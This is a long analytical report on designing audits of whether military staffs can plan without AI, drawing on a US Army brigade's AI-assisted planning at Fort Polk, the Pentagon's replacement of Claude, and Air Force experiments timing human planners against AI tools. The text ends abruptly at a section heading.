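# Testing whether military staffs can still plan without AI

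## How a military staff plans and what an exercise without AI tests

A military staff is the group of officers and enlisted personnel who gather information, prepare options and write orders for a commander. Every headquarters from the brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, upward has one. Staffs increasingly use AI for parts of this work. Language models summarize reports and draft orders, and data platforms combine intelligence from many sensors into one picture. A degraded-mode exercise removes or limits some or all of these tools, or makes them unreliable, so that observers can see what the staff still produces. The most extreme form is human-only planning, in which the staff has no AI tools and no AI-made products for the problem at hand.

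As of early December 2026, no armed force appears to have published an audit of how well an AI-using staff plans once the AI is removed. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from timed comparisons of human planners with AI, from older military skills kept in reserve, and from pilots and doctors who lost their automation. Judging how far it applies to military staffs requires knowing what a staff does day to day.

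### The seven steps

U.S. Army staffs plan using the military decision-making process, or MDMP. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) contains the current version, and an older handbook, the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), explains the process for junior leaders. Each step produces something that the next one needs.

1. Receipt of mission. The staff learns of a new task, collects maps, manuals and the higher headquarters' orders, and estimates how much time it has. The executive officer, who runs the staff, turns the estimate into a planning timeline. A first warning order gives subordinate units the type of operation, its general location and the initial timeline.
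2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the higher order requires, what the enemy, terrain, weather and civilians will permit, which forces it has and which assumptions it must make. It produces a problem statement, a short mission statement (who, what, when, where and why) and the criteria by which it will later judge plans. The commander adds an intent, meaning a description of what success would look like.
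3. Course of action development. Planners compare friendly and enemy strength, brainstorm, and match generic units to tasks. They come out with several candidate plans, each with a written statement and a sketch.
4. Course of action analysis. The staff war-games each candidate, with someone playing the enemy move by move. This yields corrected plans and a list of decisions the commander will probably face.
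5. Course of action comparison. The staff scores the surviving plans against the criteria from mission analysis and recommends one.
6. Course of action approval. The commander accepts a plan, alters it or rejects the lot. The product is a decision.
7. Orders production. The staff writes the operation order and hands it to the units that will carry it out.

AI can enter at any of these points. Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, describes one AI agent retrieving information while another develops options and a third combines the results. The Army's own experimental planner, COA-GPT, generates and compares options, and is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds (Army Research Laboratory, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, 2026). The laboratory tried it out at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026,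 but lists how generative AI shifts the responsibilities of planning staffs as a question for future work, so the Army is building the tool before it knows which skills its planners will stop using.

### What makes an option worth a commander's time

A course of action is one candidate plan for solving a military problem. Under doctrine, the staff screens each plan with five tests before spending hours war-gaming it. A *feasible* plan can accomplish the mission with the time, space and resources available. An *acceptable* plan justifies the losses and risks it involves. A *suitable* plan fits the commander's intent and guidance. A *distinguishable* plan differs significantly from the other options, for instance in its maneuver, phasing or use of reserves. A *complete* plan covers the main effort, the operations that support and supply it, and the tasks each involves. The Marine Corps Association's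 *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists the same five tests.

In an invented example, a brigade must hold a river bridge by 6 a.m. so that a relief convoy can cross. One option sends a battalion in trucks around through the hills to reach the bridge from the far bank, where the enemy is thin. This plan is acceptable because the expected losses are small relative to the bridge's value. It is suitable because it aims at what the commander asked for and follows the guidance. It is easy to distinguish from the only other option, a direct attack up the main road. It is complete because every unit has a task, including the supply company following with fuel. But it is not feasible. The hill track is 120 kilometers long, loaded trucks manage about 15 kilometers an hour on it in the dark, and the battalion cannot leave before midnight, so it would arrive at 8 a.m., two hours late.

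A plan can have a flawless sketch and flawless prose but still allow too little time for trucks to arrive. Catching the error requires dividing the distance by the trucks' speed, and someone who knows how slowly a loaded truck climbs a hill track at night. This matters for any tool whose drafts look finished immediately.

Unlike the other criteria on the list, distinguishability applies to the option set, which is all the courses of action that a staff presents together for one decision. Nobody can check it by looking at one plan. The Center for Army Lessons Learned describes a common pitfall in which a staff develops one good course of action and surrounds it with "throwaway" ones. The commander then receives three options but has in effect no choice. An exercise that scored only the best plan would miss this failure.

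### Why keep people who can plan alone

A staff's AI tools can fail or become unavailable. A field headquarters that reaches a large model over a radio or satellite link loses the model when an enemy jams the link. A cyberattack can take down the network, or leave it running but corrupt the data. An arrangement with a supplier can also collapse, as the Pentagon's did in 2026 with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

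Anthropic had refused to drop its contractual bans on certain military uses. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes the later court opinion. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude in the Iran war through Palantir's data platform, the Maven Smart System. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems, but had stopped using it by early October.

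The customer, not the supplier, withdrew the tool in this case, though a staff officer would notice little difference. The episode is weak evidence for sudden loss because users had months of notice and other models to move to. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked migration to other models, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that two more suppliers joined the department's general-purpose AI site. An abrupt cutoff is still only a fear, but it carried weight in court. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and making operations fail.

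Jamming is the harder case because it cuts off every remote model at once, so a second contract does not help. Consolidation also makes losing access more serious. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes an official as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. A headquarters that loses Maven could therefore lose several functions together, including some that predate the AI.

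The other reason for keeping human planners applies even if the tools never fail. A commander can turn down a machine's options only if somebody can produce different ones. Spotting the flaw in the hill-track plan is useful, but the staff still needs another way to secure the bridge by six. The same logic has long applied to human staffs in the handbook, under which the commander conducts a separate mission analysis as a frame of reference for quickly assessing the staff's work.

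David Guthrie, writing for an Australian Army website, fears that officers who let AI frame problems and generate options will become "validators rather than thinkers". In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) also worry about "algorithmic monoculture", in which reliance on the same models narrows the range of thinking. Both are arguments rather than measurements. A human plan may well be worse than the machine's, but it can still serve as a check, provided it comes from people who do not share the machine's mistakes and is good enough for the commander to order.

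These two reasons set different standards, so a result that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for the other. A staff that has lost its tools must complete all seven steps and issue an order that units can follow. A staff that is checking a machine, which may have finished hours earlier, can stop once it has a competing set of options, but it must deliver them before the decision is due.

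### Training, auditing and reassuring

People run exercises for at least three purposes, and the same event can look identical under each. One is training, which succeeds if the staff improves, so coaches interrupt, explain and let people try again. Hochfellner (2026) has this purpose in mind in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* when he calls for simulation-supported planning exercises with mandatory periods of reflection to strengthen independent judgment.

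An audit is meant to find out what the staff can do. The observers keep quiet, the staff gets one attempt, and a bad result is as useful as a good one. Before the audit starts, examiners need a standard to judge the staff against. Reid provides one with the "competence line", which commanders draw to separate the tasks they hand to machines, the tasks people and machines share, and those soldiers must do unaided.

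An exercise can also serve to reassure superiors. A commander wants to report that the brigade can fight without AI, and everyone involved prefers a pass, which can lead to exaggerated results. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy deaths and played down their own losses to please superiors, when the body count was the measure of progress. A later study of the war found that only 2 percent of American commanders had thought the body count an effective measure. Planning exercises are very different from body counts, but the same distortion can occur whenever subordinates control a number that their superiors want to see.

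Teaching a staff during an audit makes the audit unreliable, because a coach's hints help the staff learn but distort its score. An army can still do both in one week in the field if it audits the staff first and then bases the teaching on the weaknesses the audit exposed. Repeated audits are harder to interpret because each one also gives the staff practice. By the third round, a rising score may reflect familiarity with the exercise more than skill at planning.

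### Absent, patchy or wrong

Reid writes that soldiers must be able to fight when their systems are "wrong, unavailable, or insufficient". These are separate conditions, and a staff can handle one well and another badly.

The easiest exercise to stage is one in which someone switches the AI tools off and everybody knows it. The staff must then produce the work itself, so its members need to remember what a mission analysis contains and have enough trained people to write one by the deadline.

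Partial failure tests abilities other than manual planning. For example, the map display may load with enemy positions that are six hours old, or the model may answer questions but be unable to reach the brigade's fuel records. The staff must decide which parts of the system to keep using, and notice when repairs are taking longer than planning by hand would. Excellent manual planners can fail by waiting for the system to come back, while a team that copes well may be relying on the parts that still work and be unable to plan without them.

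The third condition is AI that runs normally but gives a bad answer. In the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, people fail to act because the system recommended nothing. In a commission error, they follow an automated cue despite signs that it is wrong. Hay cites NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper. When the cues were wrong, the crews who had them tended to follow them, and they talked less among themselves before deciding than the crews using paper.

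This finding complicates the design of an exercise. Without AI, nobody can make a commission error, because there is no cue to follow, and the staff may start talking again. So a staff that plans well without AI has not shown that it would catch a bad plan made with it. Nor does catching a bad plan show that a staff can plan without AI, since an officer can see that a machine's route is too slow without being able to organize a better one. It is unknown how strongly the cockpit result applies to an Army staff. The Modern War Institute article acknowledges this and calls for experiments at the Army's combat training centers that vary fatigue, stress, tempo and the way the AI presents its answers.

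Armed forces already prepare for failures with a PACE plan, which lists a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency means of keeping a function going. Soldiers know it best from radio communications. For planning, a brigade might list its usual AI platform, then a second supplier's model, then a laptop with stored maps and spreadsheets, then paper. The list only records what the staff intends to do, so someone also needs to have practiced planning on paper. If the alternate is another AI and it usually works, the staff may go years without using paper. The staff also has to notice a failure before it can switch to the next method. A jammed link is hard to miss, but a wrong answer from a model can look as confident as a correct one, so the staff may not realize it needs to switch.

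### What the cases have to settle

Anyone designing an audit must first choose what to remove. Switching off a chatbot is simple, but the staff begins its work by collecting the higher headquarters' intelligence products and its own running estimates, which AI may also have produced. If AI-made products stay in the exercise, the planning is not human-only. But removing all of Maven also takes away ordinary databases, so a poor result could reflect missing data rather than lost skill. The audit also needs to define "degraded-mode operations", because the WARP Act, a bill in the US Congress, has its own definition of the term.

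Such an exercise is also hard to score. The obvious measures are speed and viability, meaning whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel, time, forces and distance. Experiments at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada used both to compare human planners with AI. Neither measure would show whether a staff had padded its list of options with ones it never seriously meant to use. A score should probably also record which steps the staff skipped. Units short of time often skip some, according to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, and most trainers at the combat training centers think that omitting a step is the wrong way to save time.

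The score also needs a standard for comparison. A baseline from before AI would show whether the staff has lost ability, but not whether that ability was ever sufficient. The 2015 handbook reports, from a decade of observation, "a significant loss of unit ability to conduct a detailed MDMP", years before language models reached any headquarters. A staff in 2026 could therefore match its predecessors and still plan badly. Comparing the staff's performance with and without AI tools measures how much it depends on them. Measuring whether it can do the job requires a standard drawn from the mission, such as getting an order to subordinates by a set hour.

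Rehearsal can make all of these measures unreliable. A staff that knows the date and the scenario can prepare its products in advance, perhaps with the same AI it will have to do without during the exercise. Short notice, an unfamiliar problem and graders from outside the chain of command make that harder. They also make the exercise more expensive and more likely to produce a result that the commander would not want to report to superiors.

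## A US Army brigade that plans with AI

In April 2026 the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used a set of AI planning tools in a mock war at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three captains on its staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described the experience for the Modern War Institute. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through a defensive operation for about twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the discussion, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first-draft brigade order in the Army's format.

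The brigade produced three complete orders during the rotation, each in about 23 hours. This met an Army rule that a headquarters should use at most a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinate units, which also have to plan. If 23 hours was a third, the brigade had about 69 hours. A staff that needed 35 hours without AI would leave its battalions 34 hours instead of 46, so an examiner could use the rule to set a pass mark based on the time the mission allows. The captains write that they planned faster than most brigade staffs under similar pressure, but they report no run without AI, so it is unclear how much of the speed came from the tools.

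Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* reports a similar account from their commander, Col. Ryan Bell. The brigade had spent a year working AI into its planning, and each staff section had its own bot, a language model trained on military doctrine. Bell said the brigade could issue a warning order in under half an hour, while the captains say within one hour. They may have had different missions in mind or started timing at different points. To compare planning times, an audit would need a single log and a single definition of "finished".

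### Which tasks moved to AI

The two accounts together show who did what at each of the Army's seven planning steps.

| Step | AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Extracted tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order | Checked and interpreted the results |
| Mission analysis | Produced a structured first draft from the documents | Validated essential tasks, judged assumptions, assessed risks |
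| Course of action development | None | Built the concepts by hand at the map |
| Course of action analysis | Generated hard questions about the plan | Took the questions into a staff meeting; war-gamed |
| Course of action comparison | None reported | Not described |
| Course of action approval | None | The commander made the decision and accepted the risk |
| Orders production | Drafted orders, timelines and coordination charts | Talked the plan through and checked the drafts |

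Bell and the captains agree that people developed the courses of action, but they give different reasons. Bell's reason is technical: "Large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space." A planner choosing a firing position has to know whether a ridge hides the road and whether trucks can climb the slope behind it. The captains saw AI errors that fit this explanation, including travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes and phase lines (map lines that units use to coordinate movement) in the wrong order. But the captains' main reason is that, as a matter of principle, the commander and staff should choose how to fight.

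How long the skill will last depends on which reason is right. If the limit is technical, a better model would remove it. Bell was judging the models his brigade had in the spring of 2026, and the Army is already developing COA-GPT to generate options. A limit based on principle could survive better models, but only if commanders enforce it when they are short of time.

### Which skills would probably fade first

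Nobody has published measurements of skill loss in the brigade, so any ranking of which skills would fade first has to be inferred from how the staff and the AI divide the work. Reading and writing long orders without AI would probably fade first, since officers now start both tasks from an AI draft. Keeping timelines and coordination charts consistent by hand would fade at about the same time. Course of action development should last longer because the staff still practices it.

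Travel-time calculations are harder to classify. The brigade's section chiefs caught the AI's errors, and catching them requires much of the knowledge needed to do the calculations. But the chiefs may have gained that knowledge before they had the tools, and an officer who has only checked an AI's figures may be worse at noticing errors.

Clerical work is difficult to separate from judgment, so losing clerical skills could matter. The captains picked these tasks for AI because they involve "high clerical labor and limited conceptual judgment", but reading the division's order closely is one way planners come to understand the problem, and an officer who misses an implied task in it will plan for the wrong problem. At Fort Polk the staff built its courses of action by hand, but it worked from a mission analysis that AI had helped to draft. A staff could be good at designing a maneuver from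 a clean list of facts and still be slow to compile the list.

A staff can also lose skills when people leave. Lajeunesse and Tulskie were both due to leave for company commands that summer, and their replacements may never have planned at a brigade headquarters without AI.

### What students did with the same tools

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model during four of its five planning exercises in 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes the results, based on student surveys and the vendor's usage data. Students used the model most in mission analysis and less in later steps, although those who kept using it reported better answers. By contrast, the Fort Polk brigade also used AI late in the process, to draft its orders.

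Students were also readier to use the model outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer was much more eager to use it when playing a logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields and saw little need for it. This suggests that an audit could miss a weakness if it leaves every officer in a familiar job. The examiners might treat the logistics officer as a casualty and see whether anyone else can calculate how much fuel is needed.

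Many of the students also preferred to ask one another rather than the model. That is mildly encouraging for human-only planning, but most of them had little experience with AI, unlike a brigade that had used it for a year. Chapa and Cantu see the low use as a problem to fix. They recommend that teams compare their work with AI output at set checkpoints, including during course of action comparison and risk assessment. If staffs did this, they would be using AI in steps where the brigade reported not using it.

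The Army War College has evidence on what happens after people see a machine's plan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame on July 18, 2025, in which one team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. The organizers discouraged the team from using it at first, but once they allowed it, the players immediately asked it for a solution. The answer looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team took thirty minutes to notice. Even after they noticed, one player said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

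In another exercise that month, students drafted US policy after a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and neither the students nor the AI raised it. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that models cannot make this sort of leap, though they call their evidence anecdotal. One omission by one model is weak evidence for so broad a claim, and GPT-4o was already an old model by 2026. The exercise does show that adding AI to a group does not always reveal what the group has overlooked.

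The first game shows why examiners who want to see human-only planning in a degraded-mode exercise have to remove the AI tools before the staff receives the problem. Switching off the AI halfway through does not remove the plan it has already suggested.

### What an exercise must remove

Chat tools are the simplest item on the list, but the brigade had a bot in each section, as well as tools for transcription and mission analysis. Examiners would also have to collect phones and block private accounts. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

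Data platforms are much harder to remove, mainly because so many headquarters now rely on them. The most important is Palantir's Maven Smart System. US combatant commands worldwide were already using it heavily for planning data when NATO adopted it, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). By March 2026 NATO had installed it at its supreme headquarters in Belgium and its command in Brunssum, the Netherlands, with Norfolk, Virginia, next (Janes, 2026). The NATO version reached full operational capability on June 22. It is now cleared for use on classified networks "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities", according to a US colonel quoted in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026).

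Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that about 550 people have used Maven at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, which runs the alliance's large headquarters exercises. In 2025 the center was already training its own staff to build Maven into those exercises. Taking Maven away from the headquarters under test may therefore require another way to run the exercise.

Examiners can export unit locations, fuel stocks and maps from Maven before any software has ranked or summarized them, so that the staff keeps its ordinary records. If examiners cannot separate the records from AI output, they should note which AI products the staff still had.

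In ten days, Bell's intelligence section received more than 25,000 spot reports, which are short messages about something a soldier or drone has seen. That is about one every 35 seconds, day and night, and AI processed all of them. No section could carefully read everything that automated feeds deliver at this rate, so removing the AI changes how much the staff knows as well as how it works. Examiners could give the staff every report and see how people choose what to read, or have people filter the reports first. The two versions test different abilities, so a score on one is weak evidence of how a staff would do on the other.

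The last category is work that AI finished before the exercise began. It includes half-filled order templates, lists of likely enemy actions, and running estimates (the assessments that each staff section keeps up to date). Blank Army forms and manuals can stay. The division's order needs checking too, because an AI-made order could arrive with the tasks already sorted and half the mission analysis done. It is safest to have people outside the staff write the order by hand.

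### How a staff can seem to plan alone

Suppose a brigade knows on Monday that it will defend a valley on Wednesday. On Tuesday its bots extract the tasks from the division's order, estimate where the enemy will come from and lay out a timeline. The staff prints everything. On Wednesday morning the examiners cut the network, and the officers work with markers and paper until they issue a respectable order that evening. Nobody used an AI tool during the test, but the examiners still don't know whether the staff could have done Tuesday's work without one.

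One official told Vincent that subordinates had been ordered to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. The penalty for not doing so, as paraphrased, was that they would "not get to come into my office." In such an office, nearly every file has some AI output in it even if nobody is cheating, and staff may not remember which parts.

Inspecting files is therefore a weak safeguard, and setting a new problem works better. After collecting the tools and stored products, examiners can give the staff an order for different ground and a different enemy, so that little of the earlier work applies. They can also ask officers how they arrived at particular numbers. An officer who copied a convoy's arrival time may not be able to give the distance and speed used to calculate it.

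The captains recommend that brigades find out which AI tools work on a poor connection and rehearse planning without AI. Their rotation did not test this, because the tools ran on a connected, unclassified network that nobody was attacking.

### When the Pentagon withdrew Claude

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered a US government ban on Anthropic's models, which took a planning tool away from people who were using it. Until then, Claude had been the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). The department reportedly did not know how much its commands used Claude and had to ask them. Anyone listing tools for an exercise can expect similar gaps in knowledge.

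In March, an official said in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that staff were going back to Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets that Claude had handled. Developers stood to lose the AI agents they had built to sift data. Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir faced having to rebuild parts of its software.

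Users also lost their knowledge of how the model tended to fail. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, feared that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones, Scientific American reported in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The Pentagon had 25 heavy users in five theater commands try rival models from early March. The models answered the same prompts differently, and users got better results by rewording them for each model, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026).

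The Pentagon found replacements fairly quickly. On May 1 it signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks, as Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by September 10. He added that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster. The change was complete by October 5 and took just over seven months. Defense One's sources had predicted it would take between three months and more than a year.

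Accounts of Maven itself conflict. Michael said in September that all of its work had moved "months ago". But Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), drawing on BBC reporting, reports that Claude was still in Maven more than a month after the end-of-August deadline. Former officials and contractors said the military used it for intelligence work and operations against Iran until late September. Belfiore's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the switch had not hampered operations. Palantir sells Maven, so Sankar has an interest in saying this. Even if the claim is true, it may only mean that the old model stayed in place until the new one was ready.

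That overlap is the main reason the episode does not test planning without AI. No public report describes a headquarters that had to plan without a language model. The people who returned to Excel came closest, but the reports do not give their speed or error rate. An officer who moves from Claude to ChatGPT still begins mission analysis with an AI-written draft and gets no extra practice at reading orders.

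When Claude was withdrawn, some users put off replacing it because they were still using it to build workflows, and one federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Vincent reported in October that a group of former officials had asked an appeals court to reconsider its September decision upholding the ban. A staff in an exercise may likewise leave the hardest work until noon if it knows its tools will return then. Examiners can prevent this by making the order due before the tools come back.

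The seven months probably produced no useful record of what users could do without AI. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, published after the ban, found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affected the people using it. A former senior military official who had worked on deploying AI in combat settings suggested that, given the rush, "maybe that hasn't been put in place".

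## The Nellis experiments comparing human planners with AI

Unlike the brigade at Fort Polk, the US Air Force has timed its planners both with and without AI. In 2025 it held three experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The 805th Combat Training Squadron, headquartered at nearby Nellis Air Force Base, hosted them. In each two-week sprint, programmers worked alongside military crews to write software for one part of the crews' job, and the crews then tried it in simulated combat.

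Most of the participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft, sensors and weapons during a fight. They solve smaller problems than a brigade staff does and have minutes rather than a day. A crew might have to plan an airstrike, find new bases for aircraft whose home runway is out of action, or protect a disabled Navy ship. Its course of action lists which aircraft, weapons and support go where, and when. A brigade order must also give every subordinate unit its tasks, so the DASH timings can't serve as pass marks for an Army headquarters, though the methods carry over better.

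### The three sprints

The first sprint, in April 2025, covered an early step, deciding which actions against something on the battlefield are possible, permissible and desirable. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that a mixed US and Canadian staff ran one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that decision time fell seven-fold, and that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions and made errors about as often as people did. Henley writes for the public affairs office of the wing involved, so these are the Air Force's own figures.

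Changing the scenario kept the crews from reusing their answers. But the AI run came second, after they had practiced the task, so practice may explain part of the gain. Having half the crews start with the AI tools would separate the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

DASH-2, held in July, was about choosing the best available weapon system for a target. Six companies and a team of Air Force programmers built the AI tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Maj. Gen. Robert Claude as saying that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in about eight seconds. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as not accounting for which sensor suits the weather, and the general attributed them to developers having only two weeks to write the software.

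The speed advantage in DASH-2 depends on how one calculates it. Dividing the human planners' 16 minutes by the machines' eight seconds gives 120 to one, while comparing the time per option gives 400 to one. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the program, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times faster (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025), and an airman said the run without AI took about ten minutes. None of the accounts specifies when timing started and stopped.

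The general stressed the machines' mistakes, while Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes their accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be right if the human planners also wrote plans that would have failed.

In DASH-3, held in September, British personnel joined the Americans and Canadians, and the task was to produce complete courses of action. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. One participant, First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's answers as "about 80% solutions". The 97% is the share of options that passed, while Nguyen was describing how finished a single option was, so an option could pass and still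 need an experienced planner to complete it.

### How far to trust 48% and 97%

The published comparison is between the best AI tool and typical human crews. The Air Force has not released the share of viable plans for each of the other tools or for the best human crew. If several tools scored 60%, a headquarters that bought one at random could expect a much lower share of viable plans than the headline figure.

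The winning tool also had help from its developers, who had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use, Ohlund told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). The tool's time of under a minute does not include this work. A headquarters in the field would have to repeat it whenever a new kind of report arrived, or accept a lower score.

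The human planners were working outside their usual training. They had an hour for problems that mixed air, sea, space and cyber operations, after reading about 20 pages that included tables of missile and jammer statistics. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organizers deliberately put them under stress, and Ohlund said they often forgot or misremembered what they had read. The AI tools got the same documents, and the best ones retained everything.

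A staff that knew its equipment and its region would probably have beaten 48%, though it is unclear by how much. The unfamiliar setting was somewhat unfair to the people, but real wars also produce problems that nobody has practiced. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The low human score may therefore partly reflect a lack of training, and more practice could raise it.

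*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) qualifies the 97% figure on two grounds, the vendor's data preparation and the sprint's two-week length. The tools built in that time were rough prototypes, and Ohlund said that none was ready for operational use, but software with a longer development period could do better. The experiment also covered only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force's model lists for producing an executable plan. People supplied the weather and told the crews when an airfield had closed or a flight was late.

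A larger experiment in May 2026 combined tools for three steps. Capt. Adam Sochia said that a week earlier the team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to do one tasking, and that with the tool they could do five or six (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, 2026). By then the crew had gained a week's practice, and developers had been fixing the software. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends matched the 2025 results but analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

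None of these figures measures skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. To measure it, examiners need to test the same ability at least twice, before and after a period in which AI did the work. The 48% comes from a single experiment, so it could reflect a good crew facing an unfamiliar problem, a crew that had never been good at such problems, or one that had been better five years earlier.

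The Air Force has the start of a baseline, however. It could give some crews AI tools for a year, keep others on their old methods, then test both groups without AI on a new problem of similar difficulty. If the AI users fell to 35% while the others stayed near 48%, lost practice would be the most likely explanation, provided there were enough crews to rule out chance.

### A scorecard for human-only planning

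The Air Force compared its crews on speed, quantity and quality. An audit of human-only planning needs narrower definitions, because a staff can raise a loosely defined score without planning any better. The scorecard below has five measures, with the nearest DASH result for reference.

| Measure | What examiners record | Nearest DASH result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first usable option | Minutes from receiving the problem to submitting the first option that judges later accept | About 19 minutes for people in DASH-3, usable or not |
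| Viable share | Accepted options as a share of all those submitted | 48% for people, 97% for the best tool |
| Distinct options | Options left after judges merge near-copies | Three for people and ten for AI in DASH-2, before any merging |
| Errors found by outside judges | Number and seriousness of errors, and which ones recur across options | Machine errors roughly level with human ones; no counts |
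| Performance when the situation changes | Time to a usable revision, and the viable share of revised options | None published |

Time needs the most careful definition, because scoring speed alone rewards plans with too little detail. Suppose one crew takes four minutes to write three one-sentence options for bombing a radar, from the north, from the south, or from the sea. Another crew takes 19 minutes to write one plan, with a refueling tanker, a jamming aircraft and a time for each move. The first crew is almost five times faster and has three options instead of one. But if no tanker can reach any of its three routes, the commander can't use any of them. The scorecard records 19 minutes for the second crew and no time for the first, which never produced a usable option.

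Judges can work this out afterwards from time-stamped copies. They shouldn't tell a crew during the test that its first plan failed, because that would be coaching. The clock should start when the problem arrives and keep running while people sort the data, a step the DASH-3 timing left out for the best tool.

CADET, an older Army planning program whose development began in 1996, offers a model for the judging. It turned a commander's rough sketch into a schedule of hundreds of tasks. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) describes a comparison with human staffs on five scenarios, in which nine officers graded the plans in random order. The grades were similar, although the human plans had taken about 16 person-hours each and the CADET plans about 0.4, including a person's time.

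Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) add in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* that the researchers disguised the plans so that the judges couldn't tell which came from the machine. The judges gave each plan one grade from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility and another for completeness, which would have exposed the three-sentence plans above. Their grades varied so widely that one judge's opinion is a poor basis for passing or failing a staff. An audit therefore needs several judges for each plan and should publish the spread of their grades as well as the average. The Air Force's published accounts of DASH-3 don't describe who decided that a plan was viable, or whether those people knew who had written it.

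Counting distinct options matters because software can produce variations almost without limit. In DASH-2, two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading 6,000 solutions at a minute each would take 100 hours. The software's ranking of its suggestions helps, but the top ten may be ten versions of one idea. Human staffs can pad their lists too, and doctrine guards against this by testing whether options are distinguishable. A practical rule is to count two options as distinct only if no single likely enemy action would ruin both.

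The last measure tests whether the staff understands its own plan. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the squadron's scenarios in a later sprint included real-time changes to the rules of engagement. Examiners could do something similar by announcing, ten minutes after the staff submits its options, that the tanker has broken down. The change has to make the staff's preferred option unworkable, or a staff that does nothing will get full marks. Examiners therefore need to prepare several changes and pick one after seeing the plan.

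### What a set of three options is worth

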